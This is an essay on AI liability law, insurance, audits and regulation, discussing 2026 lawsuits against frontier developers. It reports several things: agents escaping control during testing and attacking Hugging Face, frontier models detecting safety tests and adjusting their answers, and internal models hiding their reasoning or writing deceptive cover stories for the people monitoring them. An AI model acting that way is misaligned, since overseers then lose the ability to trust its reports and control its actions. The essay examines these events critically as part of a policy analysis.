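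Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. Victims must still show that the company's conduct led to their injury, and much of the evidence is in the company's own files. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company may avoid investigating or recording dangers because its records could later help victims prove negligence. Two OpenAI employees reportedly sent executives written warnings before the Hugging Face breach, and plaintiffs look for documents like these. A company that has to hand over such warnings may fix the problem next time, or it may ask its staff to stop writing them down.

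When a criminal uses an AI model to do harm, the developer can argue that the crime, not its own carelessness, was the cause. American courts now tend to accept this argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. Frontier developers would find that hard to claim, because they have published thresholds for models that could help people build weapons. But judges have some freedom in deciding what is foreseeable, and some have protected gun makers from lawsuits over shootings because they thought such suits undesirable. Congress gave gun makers and dealers wide protection in 2005. Nuclear power law is stricter, and an operator with inadequate security remains liable for what intruders do. Nobody knows which example courts will follow for AI, and the answer could differ from state to state.

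Nobody could sue over human extinction, and Weil points out that a smaller catastrophe could disrupt society enough to stop the legal system from working. Even if courts still function, judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an enormous award unfair. Cases can also take years or decades, so an executive who expects AI to transform the economy within three years may not worry much about a judgment ten years away.

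### The lawsuits and investigations of 2026

Several cases now test the limits of existing law. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to users of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence and strict liability among the claims, so the courts may have to decide how both apply to a frontier developer. But because the case concerns a consumer product, it may not settle what a developer owes to people who don't use its products.

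Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, filed the first of two suits over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and of unfair business practices. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group objects to OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which is the economists' argument about external costs made in a lawsuit. The group asks for an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly causing such a breach again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

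California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a larger case on 16 November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Bonta alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). If that is true, private victims of the undisclosed incidents may not know they have anything to sue over. The state alleges that OpenAI answered even its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

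The fines could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would come to $400,000 if a court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations by both. The court might count many more violations, though, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, which could cost the company far more.

A court order to change those practices might matter most. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that the whole community shares, and wants a judge to make the company stop. Such an order could prevent a catastrophe, and it would bind OpenAI even if the company couldn't pay for the damage one would cause. This is the best evidence in the 2026 cases that existing law can do more than compensate victims. But a judge who told OpenAI how to test its models would be doing much of a regulator's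 work, one company at a time. OpenAI spokesperson Pusateri has complained that the state is singling the company out over a problem that every major developer has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Federal officials are using existing law too. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to Axios.

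Anthropic also had to describe its risks to investors in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public. The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warned that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that damages and ordinary insurance will cover a catastrophe.

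### Repairs that would change the law

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make liability work for very large harms. These proposals would need new statutes or new doctrine from judges, so a defender of voluntary responsibility who adopts them has abandoned that position in favor of liability reform.

Weil wants courts to hold developers strictly liable and, after a near miss, to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might fail to find enough volunteers and manipulate people into taking part, and some of them might fall ill. Compensation would be modest. But the system was willing to deceive people, and a more patient system might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk too. The Hugging Face breach, in which agents escaped control but did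 limited damage, seems like a natural candidate for such damages.

The proposal works only if near misses are common enough. If N of them happen for every catastrophe, and the company can pay at most A each time, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe of up to N × A. For a $10 trillion catastrophe and a company worth $500 billion, N must be at least 20. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, a court would need to award only $10 billion in punitive damages each time. With 10, even taking the company's full value each time would cover just half the harm. Weil accepts that if near misses are likely to be rare, society may need a regulator to approve models before release.

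Courts would also have to estimate the damage from a disaster that did not happen. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, a punitive award of $10 billion would be a thousand times the compensation.

Compulsory insurance addresses the asset limit more directly. A company with $500 billion has little reason to buy cover for a $2 trillion disaster, because the extra $1.5 trillion would protect only the victims. If the law requires the cover anyway, the company has to pay a yearly premium for harm that it would otherwise have left to others. Insurance also creates moral hazard, the temptation to be less careful because someone else will pay. Trout argues that insurance makes companies safer only if the insurer more than offsets this temptation, for instance by inspecting them,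 charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them.

Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure their catastrophic risks with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout doubts that such a specialised insurer would appear without a legal mandate. American nuclear power has had compulsory insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but Congress also capped the industry's liability at the insurance available. The cap limits what victims can collect, however large the accident.

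Investors could take on some of the risk that insurers refuse. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them high interest. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the fund pays out and the investors lose their money. An independent index of each developer's safety practices would help set the interest rate, so careless developers would pay more.

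The proposal assumes that investors would want 10–14% a year and that five developers would each pay about $10 million, which would support a fund of $350–500 million. The fund might grow to $3–5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover 0.05% of a $10 trillion harm, so the bonds would be more useful as a public measure of how dangerous investors think each company is than as compensation. A developer could issue them today without a new law. But a company that could never pay for the disaster has little reason to buy much of this protection, and the proposal suggests that regulators could require such protection as a condition of a licence.

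Friedman would instead make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Riskier companies would owe a larger share, based on measures such as the computing power they use and their revenue from AI. If five developers were each worth $500 billion, they could cover $2.5 trillion, which is a quarter of a $10 trillion harm, instead of the twentieth that one could cover alone. But they might well be worth much less after a catastrophe, since one caused by a single company's AI would probably scare investors away from all of them.

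In the simplest version, the responsible company loses everything before its rivals pay anything, so its own incentives hardly change. But each rival would have a financial reason to find out whether the others were being careless, to share safety tools with them and to press for common standards. Friedman suggests that Congress include an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate in this way without fear of a lawsuit. The scheme would also need courts that regularly hold developers liable, because otherwise rivals would have no reason to expect to pay.

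## Expert knowledge and the right to decide

A regulator who judges a company's precautions before any harm occurs usually knows much less than the company. Supporters of voluntary responsibility therefore argue that the people who know a system best should decide how to make it safe. Critics reply that outsiders then can't check those decisions, and that knowing the size of a risk doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on others.

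### What developers know

A frontier developer sees its model before anyone else does. It has the training records, the logs of what agents did during tests and the specialists who can interpret them. It can also act quickly. If its staff discover on Monday that a model has learned to recognise a safety test, they may have a different test by Friday. If a regulation required the old test, the agency might need months to replace it, and companies would have to keep running it until then even though it no longer worked.

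Schuett and colleagues accept most of this argument, yet they reject self-regulation. Their proposals rest on seven assumptions:

1. Nobody understands the risks of frontier AI well, and the risks change quickly.
2. Many safety practices are so new that it is often unclear what a company should do.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
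5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
7. Developers can cope with legal requirements that leave some uncertainty.

Supporters of voluntary responsibility expect developers to innovate best because they employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them far more than other research institutions and can give them unrestricted access to models. OpenAI, for example, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Detailed rules could discourage such work, because a company that must use a prescribed method gains little by finding a better one.

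A supporter of voluntary responsibility could agree with nearly everything on the list except the claim about incentives. But that claim changes the conclusion, because a company may know how to make its system safer and still find that doing so is unprofitable. Under the broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend, the law would set a goal, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. If one of the assumptions turned out to be wrong, they think more detailed rules might be better, and they don't suggest that governments should then leave the companies alone.

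### Judging a practice without designing it

This plan needs officials who can judge precautions they could not have devised themselves. Schuett and colleagues think assessing a safety practice is much easier than specifying one. The developer could be required to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. Officials would look for weak steps in the argument and consult independent specialists where they lacked expertise.

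Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. An official who could not build such a filter can still ask how many times a user may try. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The official can also ask who wrote the test requests and whether the writers tried to disguise them.

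But Schuett and colleagues offer little evidence for this assumption, and some features of frontier AI make it doubtful. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites evidence that frontier models detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their answers. An official with full access to a model's weights and training logs might still not know what the model would do in use.

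Developers have this problem too. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to researchers, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A developer surely knows more about its model than a regulator does. But the argument for leaving the decision to the developer requires it to know enough to make that decision, not just more than a poorly informed official.

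### When only the company knows

The argument from knowledge also undermines other parts of the case for voluntary responsibility. Customers, recruits and investors can reward care only if they can recognise it. If outsiders know too little to regulate a developer, they probably also know too little to tell a careful developer from one that only looks careful. A company that spends heavily on precautions may then end up with the same reputation as one that only pays for a well-written report.

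A company can look careful without lying, because it chooses what to test. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, describing the standard practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". If a dangerous model passes any one version of a safety test half the time, a company that tries four versions and publishes only the best result has a 94% chance of getting a pass to publish, assuming the results are independent. The published result would be true, but readers would not know about the other three tests.

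Companies also choose their own thresholds. Rost cites a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, which found that the companies' policies share no common threshold for a dangerous capability. Two developers can therefore each report that a model is below the threshold and mean different things. Companies also choose which incidents to publish, at least where no law requires a report. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about this kind of choice.

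Economists have a good reply to the worry that companies will stay silent. A careful company gains by publishing proof of its care, so outsiders can assume the worst about any company that publishes nothing. Every company except the most careless then has a reason to publish. But this works only if outsiders can check the evidence and know what evidence exists, since nobody will assume the worst about a test they have never heard of. Forcing companies to publish everything also has a drawback. *Independent evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, warns that pressure to open internal evaluations to outsiders may make companies examine themselves less rigorously.

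Outsiders can try a released model, but not one that a company uses only internally. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face break-in. People at both companies are now debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them internal. That would protect the public from some misuse but leave each company as almost the only judge of its models' behaviour. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

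The people who know the most may also disagree with those who decide. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

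Mills does not name the sources or say what share of the staff "many" means, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the story is weak evidence about what most staff think. It is better evidence that a company has no single expert opinion that everyone else could defer to. If the researchers who study a model think it too dangerous and the chief executive disagrees, the argument from knowledge supports letting the researchers decide, but voluntary responsibility leaves the decision to the chief executive.

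### Auditors whom the companies choose

An independent audit could solve much of this problem, because outsiders would not need to understand the model if they could trust somebody who had examined it. The Joint Commitment promises an independent auditor, which is its most important concession to people who doubt the companies' own reports.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the promise but sees a large gap in it, because the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls to judge whether they work. It could also agree on a narrow scope with the auditor, and readers could then mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships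 and independent review of the auditors' work.

Price competition makes the gap worse. An auditor at A-LIGN, another assessment firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't." If the public cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, a developer has little reason to pay for the thorough one.

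Both writers have an interest in the matter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and accreditation rules would shut out some cheaper rivals. But critics who sell no audits have similar concerns. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Google and Meta, which both signed the accord, are Brookings donors, so his criticism does not favor the institution's funders.

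The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published two weeks before the accord, warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main causes of risk or protect companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change much of what employers did. Miranda Bogen, one of its writers, had already described in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025) how vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous while ignoring real risks.

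Payment is another difficulty. In ordinary financial auditing, a company chooses its auditor, pays it and can fire it. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, argues that this arrangement rewards auditors for pleasing their clients. The incentive could be stronger in frontier auditing because only six companies signed the accord, so an auditor that specialised in them might lose a sixth of its income if one left.

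Auditors do have reputations to protect, since a report from a firm known for leniency is worth less to the client. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and WorldCom, had the same incentive, yet it collapsed after their frauds came to light. The SEC's *Audit Regulators and Cliff Hangers* recounts how the scandal led Congress to set up a public body to oversee auditors.

Assessors who take no fee can still depend on the developer for access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government, but Rost notes that developers cooperate voluntarily and may stop at any time. If one refuses, no rule requires anybody to tell Parliament or the public. A member of the research group Redwood, commenting on the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, calls the tension between honest criticism and good relations with developers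 "pretty concerning". The commenter adds that Redwood could survive without official relationships. An assessor that can do without them can speak more freely but may have less access.

Companies could voluntarily fix some of these faults by paying into a common fund, letting an outside body assign auditors at random, and allowing the auditors to publish unfavourable findings. Such an audit would be far better than none, and even a narrow one can catch a company that claims to have a control it never installed. But a company could still leave the scheme when it expects a bad report, which is when the public most needs one.

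A legal requirement does not produce good auditors by itself, either. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objects that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not yet exist. The shortage of qualified people will affect both voluntary and compulsory audits. But a law can at least prevent the developer from setting the auditor's standards or refusing the audit.

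### Who may impose a risk

Even if an auditor confirmed that a developer's estimate of the danger was exactly right, people could still ask who gave the company permission to create that danger. An engineer may know better than anyone how likely a dam is to burst. That knowledge helps the town below make a good decision, but it doesn't entitle the engineer to decide, without the town's consent, that it should live with the risk.

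Schuett and colleagues make this one of their reasons for rejecting self-regulation. They argue that frontier AI will probably transform society, so democratic governments should have a say in how companies develop and use it. Wheeler, in *The empty national AI policy framework*, asks whether the rules for AI will come from the people who hold the power or from "democratic institutions answerable to the public". Khanna (2026), a member of Congress who represents Silicon Valley, wrote after the accord that the country does not let airlines, nuclear operators or drug manufacturers certify themselves.

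Rost turns this sort of objection into a scorecard. The paper rates six arrangements for governing AI on six criteria from political theory, on a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. The voluntary commitments include promises that companies made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as well as their safety frameworks. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

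| Criterion | Question | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | US rules for AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement justify its decisions in terms that the people subject to them could accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
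| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct, limit or stop the AI system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions effectively? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Do decisions rest at the lowest level that can handle them? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement keep working when part of it fails? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

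Voluntary commitments do worst of the six arrangements. Rost acknowledges that the companies have invested more in safety than any law required, but objects that they define safety themselves, measure their own success and interpret the results.

Rost devised the framework and made all the ratings alone, and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. The comparison with medical devices is slightly unfair to the AI companies, because most of those devices use narrow systems that officials can still assess. Legitimacy also gets a low mark largely because the companies' promises lack democratic authorisation, as voluntary promises do almost by definition. A reader who does not already think such authorisation is necessary will learn little from that mark.

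The marks for accountability and resilience are more informative because they depend on whether anyone outside the company can find a failure and respond to it. Some of the evidence behind them is already out of date. Rost described companies' own reports as the only accountability mechanism, but the September accord promises outside auditors, and California can now penalise a large developer that ignores its published framework. These changes might raise the accountability mark from "failing" to "strained", mostly because of the California law.

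### Risks that nobody votes on

Defenders can reply that companies routinely impose risks on strangers. Airlines fly over houses and lorries carry chemicals through towns without a public vote on each journey. Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would stop almost all activity, including much that makes people safer. Defenders can add that voluntary responsibility has some democratic backing, because American voters elected the president who announced the accord, and their representatives in Congress could replace it with a law at any time.

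This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks all risk requires individual consent. But people tolerate the lorry partly because of the public rules around it. Legislators set speed limits and standards for chemical tanks, and require insurance. Residents can vote for stricter rules or claim compensation after a crash, and they buy goods that arrive by lorry. They cannot refuse the risk of a particular journey, but they have some control over the general terms.

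Suppose a company in California runs an unreleased model that, by its own honest estimate, adds a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot doesn't know about the model, cannot move out of its reach, has no vote in the United States and has little hope of compensation. Nearly all the features that make the lorry's risk tolerable are absent. The farmer might benefit from medicines that the model helps discover, but nobody has asked whether that is a fair exchange, and the company makes the decision and keeps the profits.

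The reply therefore fails in the kind of case that matters most here. However, the democratic argument also has a limit, because an American licensing agency would not give the farmer a vote either. It would answer to American voters, who share the danger and don't own the company. That would be an improvement, but the farmer still would not have consented. Applied consistently, the argument points towards international agreement, which is much harder to achieve than a national law.

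The argument also doesn't show how strict the rules should be. If Congress debated the danger openly and voted to leave it to the companies, Americans could still object that the decision was bad because of the incentives companies face, but they could no longer complain that nobody with authority had made it. No such vote backed the accord.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Recent polls suggest that American voters would not leave the matter to the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey released the day after the accord, found that 3% of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% not so much, and 45% none at all.

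A person may distrust executives and regulators equally, so distrust of executives is not quite the same as opposition to self-regulation. On a question closer to that issue, 86% favoured requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were against. Including this drawback makes the result more convincing than a simple question about safety would be. But the question left out other drawbacks, such as losing ground to China, and "independent safety standards" could mean anything from an industry code to a licence.

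A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about some of these competing aims. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

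Large majorities can be wrong about technical questions, and few respondents will have studied frontier AI. The polls are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the systems are or which precautions would work. They are more relevant to the claim that the public has accepted the risk through its elected leaders, because 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Few respondents, though, thought either major party had an advantage in dealing with the technology.

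## The risk that government would do worse

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but officials could get those standards wrong. A regulator might demand useless precautions, shield large companies from competition or hold back valuable systems for no benefit. So even if frontier developers take too little care, regulation wouldn't necessarily improve matters. A fair comparison would account for the faults of both companies and governments.

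The imaginary company with $500 billion turned down three worthwhile safety measures. Together they would have cost $30 billion and prevented $87.5 billion of expected harm, so a regulator that required them would leave society $57.5 billion better off. But if the regulator also caused $60 billion of needless delay and paperwork, society would be $2.5 billion worse off than if the company had been left alone.

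Some critics think governments routinely make mistakes on that scale. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, describe as a limited role for government, with the state enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* quotes Thierer's remark that America has no "Federal Computer Commission" and relies instead on laws and agencies that are older than computing. Thierer's position is close to voluntary responsibility, and the success of the American computer industry is the most persuasive example in its favor.

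### Officials have poor incentives too

*AI Regulation Is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) in effect applies the argument about external costs to governments. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm live abroad or in the future and cannot vote in the next election, so officials have little reason to protect them. Governments already leave large debts to later generations and spend billions subsidising fossil fuels. Tabarrok accepts that AI companies create external costs and may race too fast, but wants a reason to believe that governments would reliably improve the companies' incentives.

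A government's share of a global harm can be about as small as a company's. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a government that cared only about Americans would ignore 96% of the deaths in a pandemic that killed the same share of people in every country. The imaginary company bears 5% of a $10 trillion harm, but its share shrinks as the harm grows, to 0.5% at $100 trillion, while the government's share stays the same. A government also has far more of its own people to lose than a company does.

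In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, one reader asked why anyone would distrust governments for being short-sighted but trust firms that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that firms weigh the future better because it affects what they are worth today. A farmer who is about to retire will not exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. This is a good answer for damage to the farm itself, but if the farmer's chemicals poison a neighbour's well, the price of the farm may not fall.

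Tabarrok also fears that even a successful safety campaign could backfire. American environmentalists won powerful laws in the 1970s, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires reviews of many construction projects. According to Tabarrok, the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, so it obstructs the shift to clean energy. Legislators might similarly use fear of AI catastrophe for other purposes. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a senator quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

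One reader thought this too gloomy, because the Biden administration had just given the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano a senior post in its AI safety body. But Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after succeeding him. Official interest in catastrophic risk can evidently disappear after one election, which is closer to what Tabarrok would predict than to the reader's view.

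### Rules that outlast their usefulness

Regulators can lock in an immature practice by writing it into law. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. California legislators came close to a similar mistake with SB 1047, the state's earlier AI bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to lower the threshold.

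Companies can also exploit the definition of a new model. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that companies will present a dangerous new model as a slightly improved old one to avoid costly recertification, and compares this to Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The EU's AI Act may make this possible, since Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

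Winter and Bullock propose either letting an agency update the definitions or requiring companies to manage their risks by methods they choose themselves. Either would make the law more flexible but also give unelected officials more power. A reader of the LessWrong post replied that regulation has made air travel extremely safe overall, despite the regulator's failure with Boeing's 737 MAX. Judging regulation by that failure alone would be like judging frontier developers only by the Hugging Face breach.

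### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that licensing could easily lead to it. A newcomer would need permission before building a model as good as the best existing ones, while the established companies already had theirs. The essay replies to Anderljung and colleagues' proposals for regulation, and Howard points out that many contributors to those proposals had connections to OpenAI or Google. According to the law firm Jones Walker, David Sacks made a similar accusation in October 2025, calling Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

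Legislators can limit this danger by exempting small companies, as SB 1047 would have done, though a fixed exemption may become outdated. Stopping large companies from influencing officials is harder, but they can use that influence to prevent rules as well as to shape them. In May 2026, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on the voluntary review of new models, then cancelled the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute calls stopped the draft order even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Jones Walker names Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, as one of the callers.

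The risk that companies will capture a regulator is an odd reason to leave the decision to those companies. A commenter on the LessWrong post made this point, observing that capture is a problem only because people trust the companies less than the government. Howard could correctly reply that a captured regulator does extra damage by keeping rivals out, but fewer rivals can also mean less danger, as Armstrong and colleagues showed with their race model.

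Fear of capture can also lead people to favour simpler rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly out of disillusionment with this problem, expected rules based on tests and safeguards might spare the big companies that most needed to stop. In the comments on Tabarrok's essay, he favoured making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, and thought a general pause would be harder to capture than more complicated proposals. A reply to *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a summary of the economist's case for a hands-off approach, similarly argues that an international pause would be better because it would demand less technical competence from governments. Doubts about officials' competence can therefore lead people to support much stricter policies than Cochrane or Tabarrok would want.

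### Power in fewer hands

Howard's greater fear is that safety rules would concentrate power. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, any more than a computer or a pen.
2. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the full model and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
3. The companies that run the service keep full access, which is worth far more.
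4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those companies could become more powerful than any state, and everybody else will have a strong motive to steal their models.

Howard would rather see powerful models released openly, so that many more people could study them and defend against misuse. Under this proposal, governments would regulate risky uses, such as medicine, instead of model development. Howard argues that developing a model cannot do harm because a model does nothing until someone uses it.

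Part of this has already happened without any licensing law, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep their most powerful models to themselves. Voluntary responsibility leaves that choice to the companies, so it can produce the concentration Howard fears. The Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing, also makes it hard to confine regulation to finished products. If testing counts as a form of use, a law on use would have to cover much of what happens inside a developer.

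Howard's argument against licensing is forceful because a licensing board would decide who may build a very powerful technology. But Howard doesn't really support voluntary responsibility. Howard favors mandatory disclosure and approvingly quotes the policy expert Marietje Schaake, who wants chief executives kept away from AI regulation.

The state could abuse such power too. Richard Ngo, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, thought the strictest proposals had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or because governments would prove worse than companies at aligning AI. Another commenter, Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarian rule, argued that AI itself makes such rule more likely, and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it.

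### What national rules cannot reach

Governments want AI for their armed forces. Tabarrok compares AI to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations while building thousands of weapons. If regulation slowed private companies but spared the military, the most dangerous uses would advance faster than the rest.

However, a government can build military AI whether or not it regulates companies. One of Tabarrok's readers added that if companies do most of the basic research, slowing them down would slow military AI too. Winter and Bullock accept that overregulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. But they note that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Whether AI is better compared to nuclear power or to nuclear weapons depends on how dangerous one expects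 it to become.

Companies might also leave. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, contrasts AI developers with banks, which need a charter and access to the central bank. A frontier developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model. Koonin adds that AI development does not leave the physical traces that let inspectors find nuclear programmes, since people can copy a model in seconds and train one on rented computers.

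The argument that regulation would drive companies abroad is more convincing for small models than for frontier ones. Anthropic's large commitments to buy computing power would make a move expensive, and a government can regulate what a foreign company sells in its market. Rivalry with China makes politicians more afraid of losing companies. Abiri (2025) answers in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries that dismantle safety rules to win a race create a danger they all share.

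Koonin stresses the limits of regulation and opposes requiring approval before release, but still recommends a binding rule that goes well beyond voluntary responsibility. Frontier developers in the United States would have to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and share them confidentially with a government body that could require developers to reduce risks. Koonin insists only that nobody mistake this for control over AI worldwide.

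### When waiting pays

"We have time," Howard wrote in 2023, arguing that governments should not rush into rules they might be unable to undo, because people would learn more about AI each year. The essay cited an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was less than 1%. That estimate now looks far too confident, since by April 2026 engineers at some frontier developers were reporting that current models wrote most of the code for the next ones. But waiting can still be sensible if governments learn quickly and can repair the harm done in the meantime.

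Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new kind of system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that the government will know for certain whether it is in two years. A rule that makes the system safe costs $30 billion every two years. Without the rule, a dangerous system does $100 billion of harm every two years.

The expected cost is lowest, at $26 billion, if the government waits. That includes $20 billion of expected harm in the first period and an expected $6 billion afterward, when the government adopts the rule only if the system has proved dangerous. If it adopts the rule at once and repeals it if the news is good, the total is $36 billion. If it can never repeal the rule, the total is $60 billion.

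Now suppose that a dangerous system would do $500 billion of harm in the first period and that no later rule could undo it, perhaps because thousands of people had copied the model. Waiting then costs 20% of $500 billion, or $100 billion.

| | Rule now, repealed if the system is safe | Rule now, never repealed | Wait two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A later rule stops the harm** | $36 billion | $60 billion | $26 billion |
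| **Nobody can undo the harm** | $36 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion |

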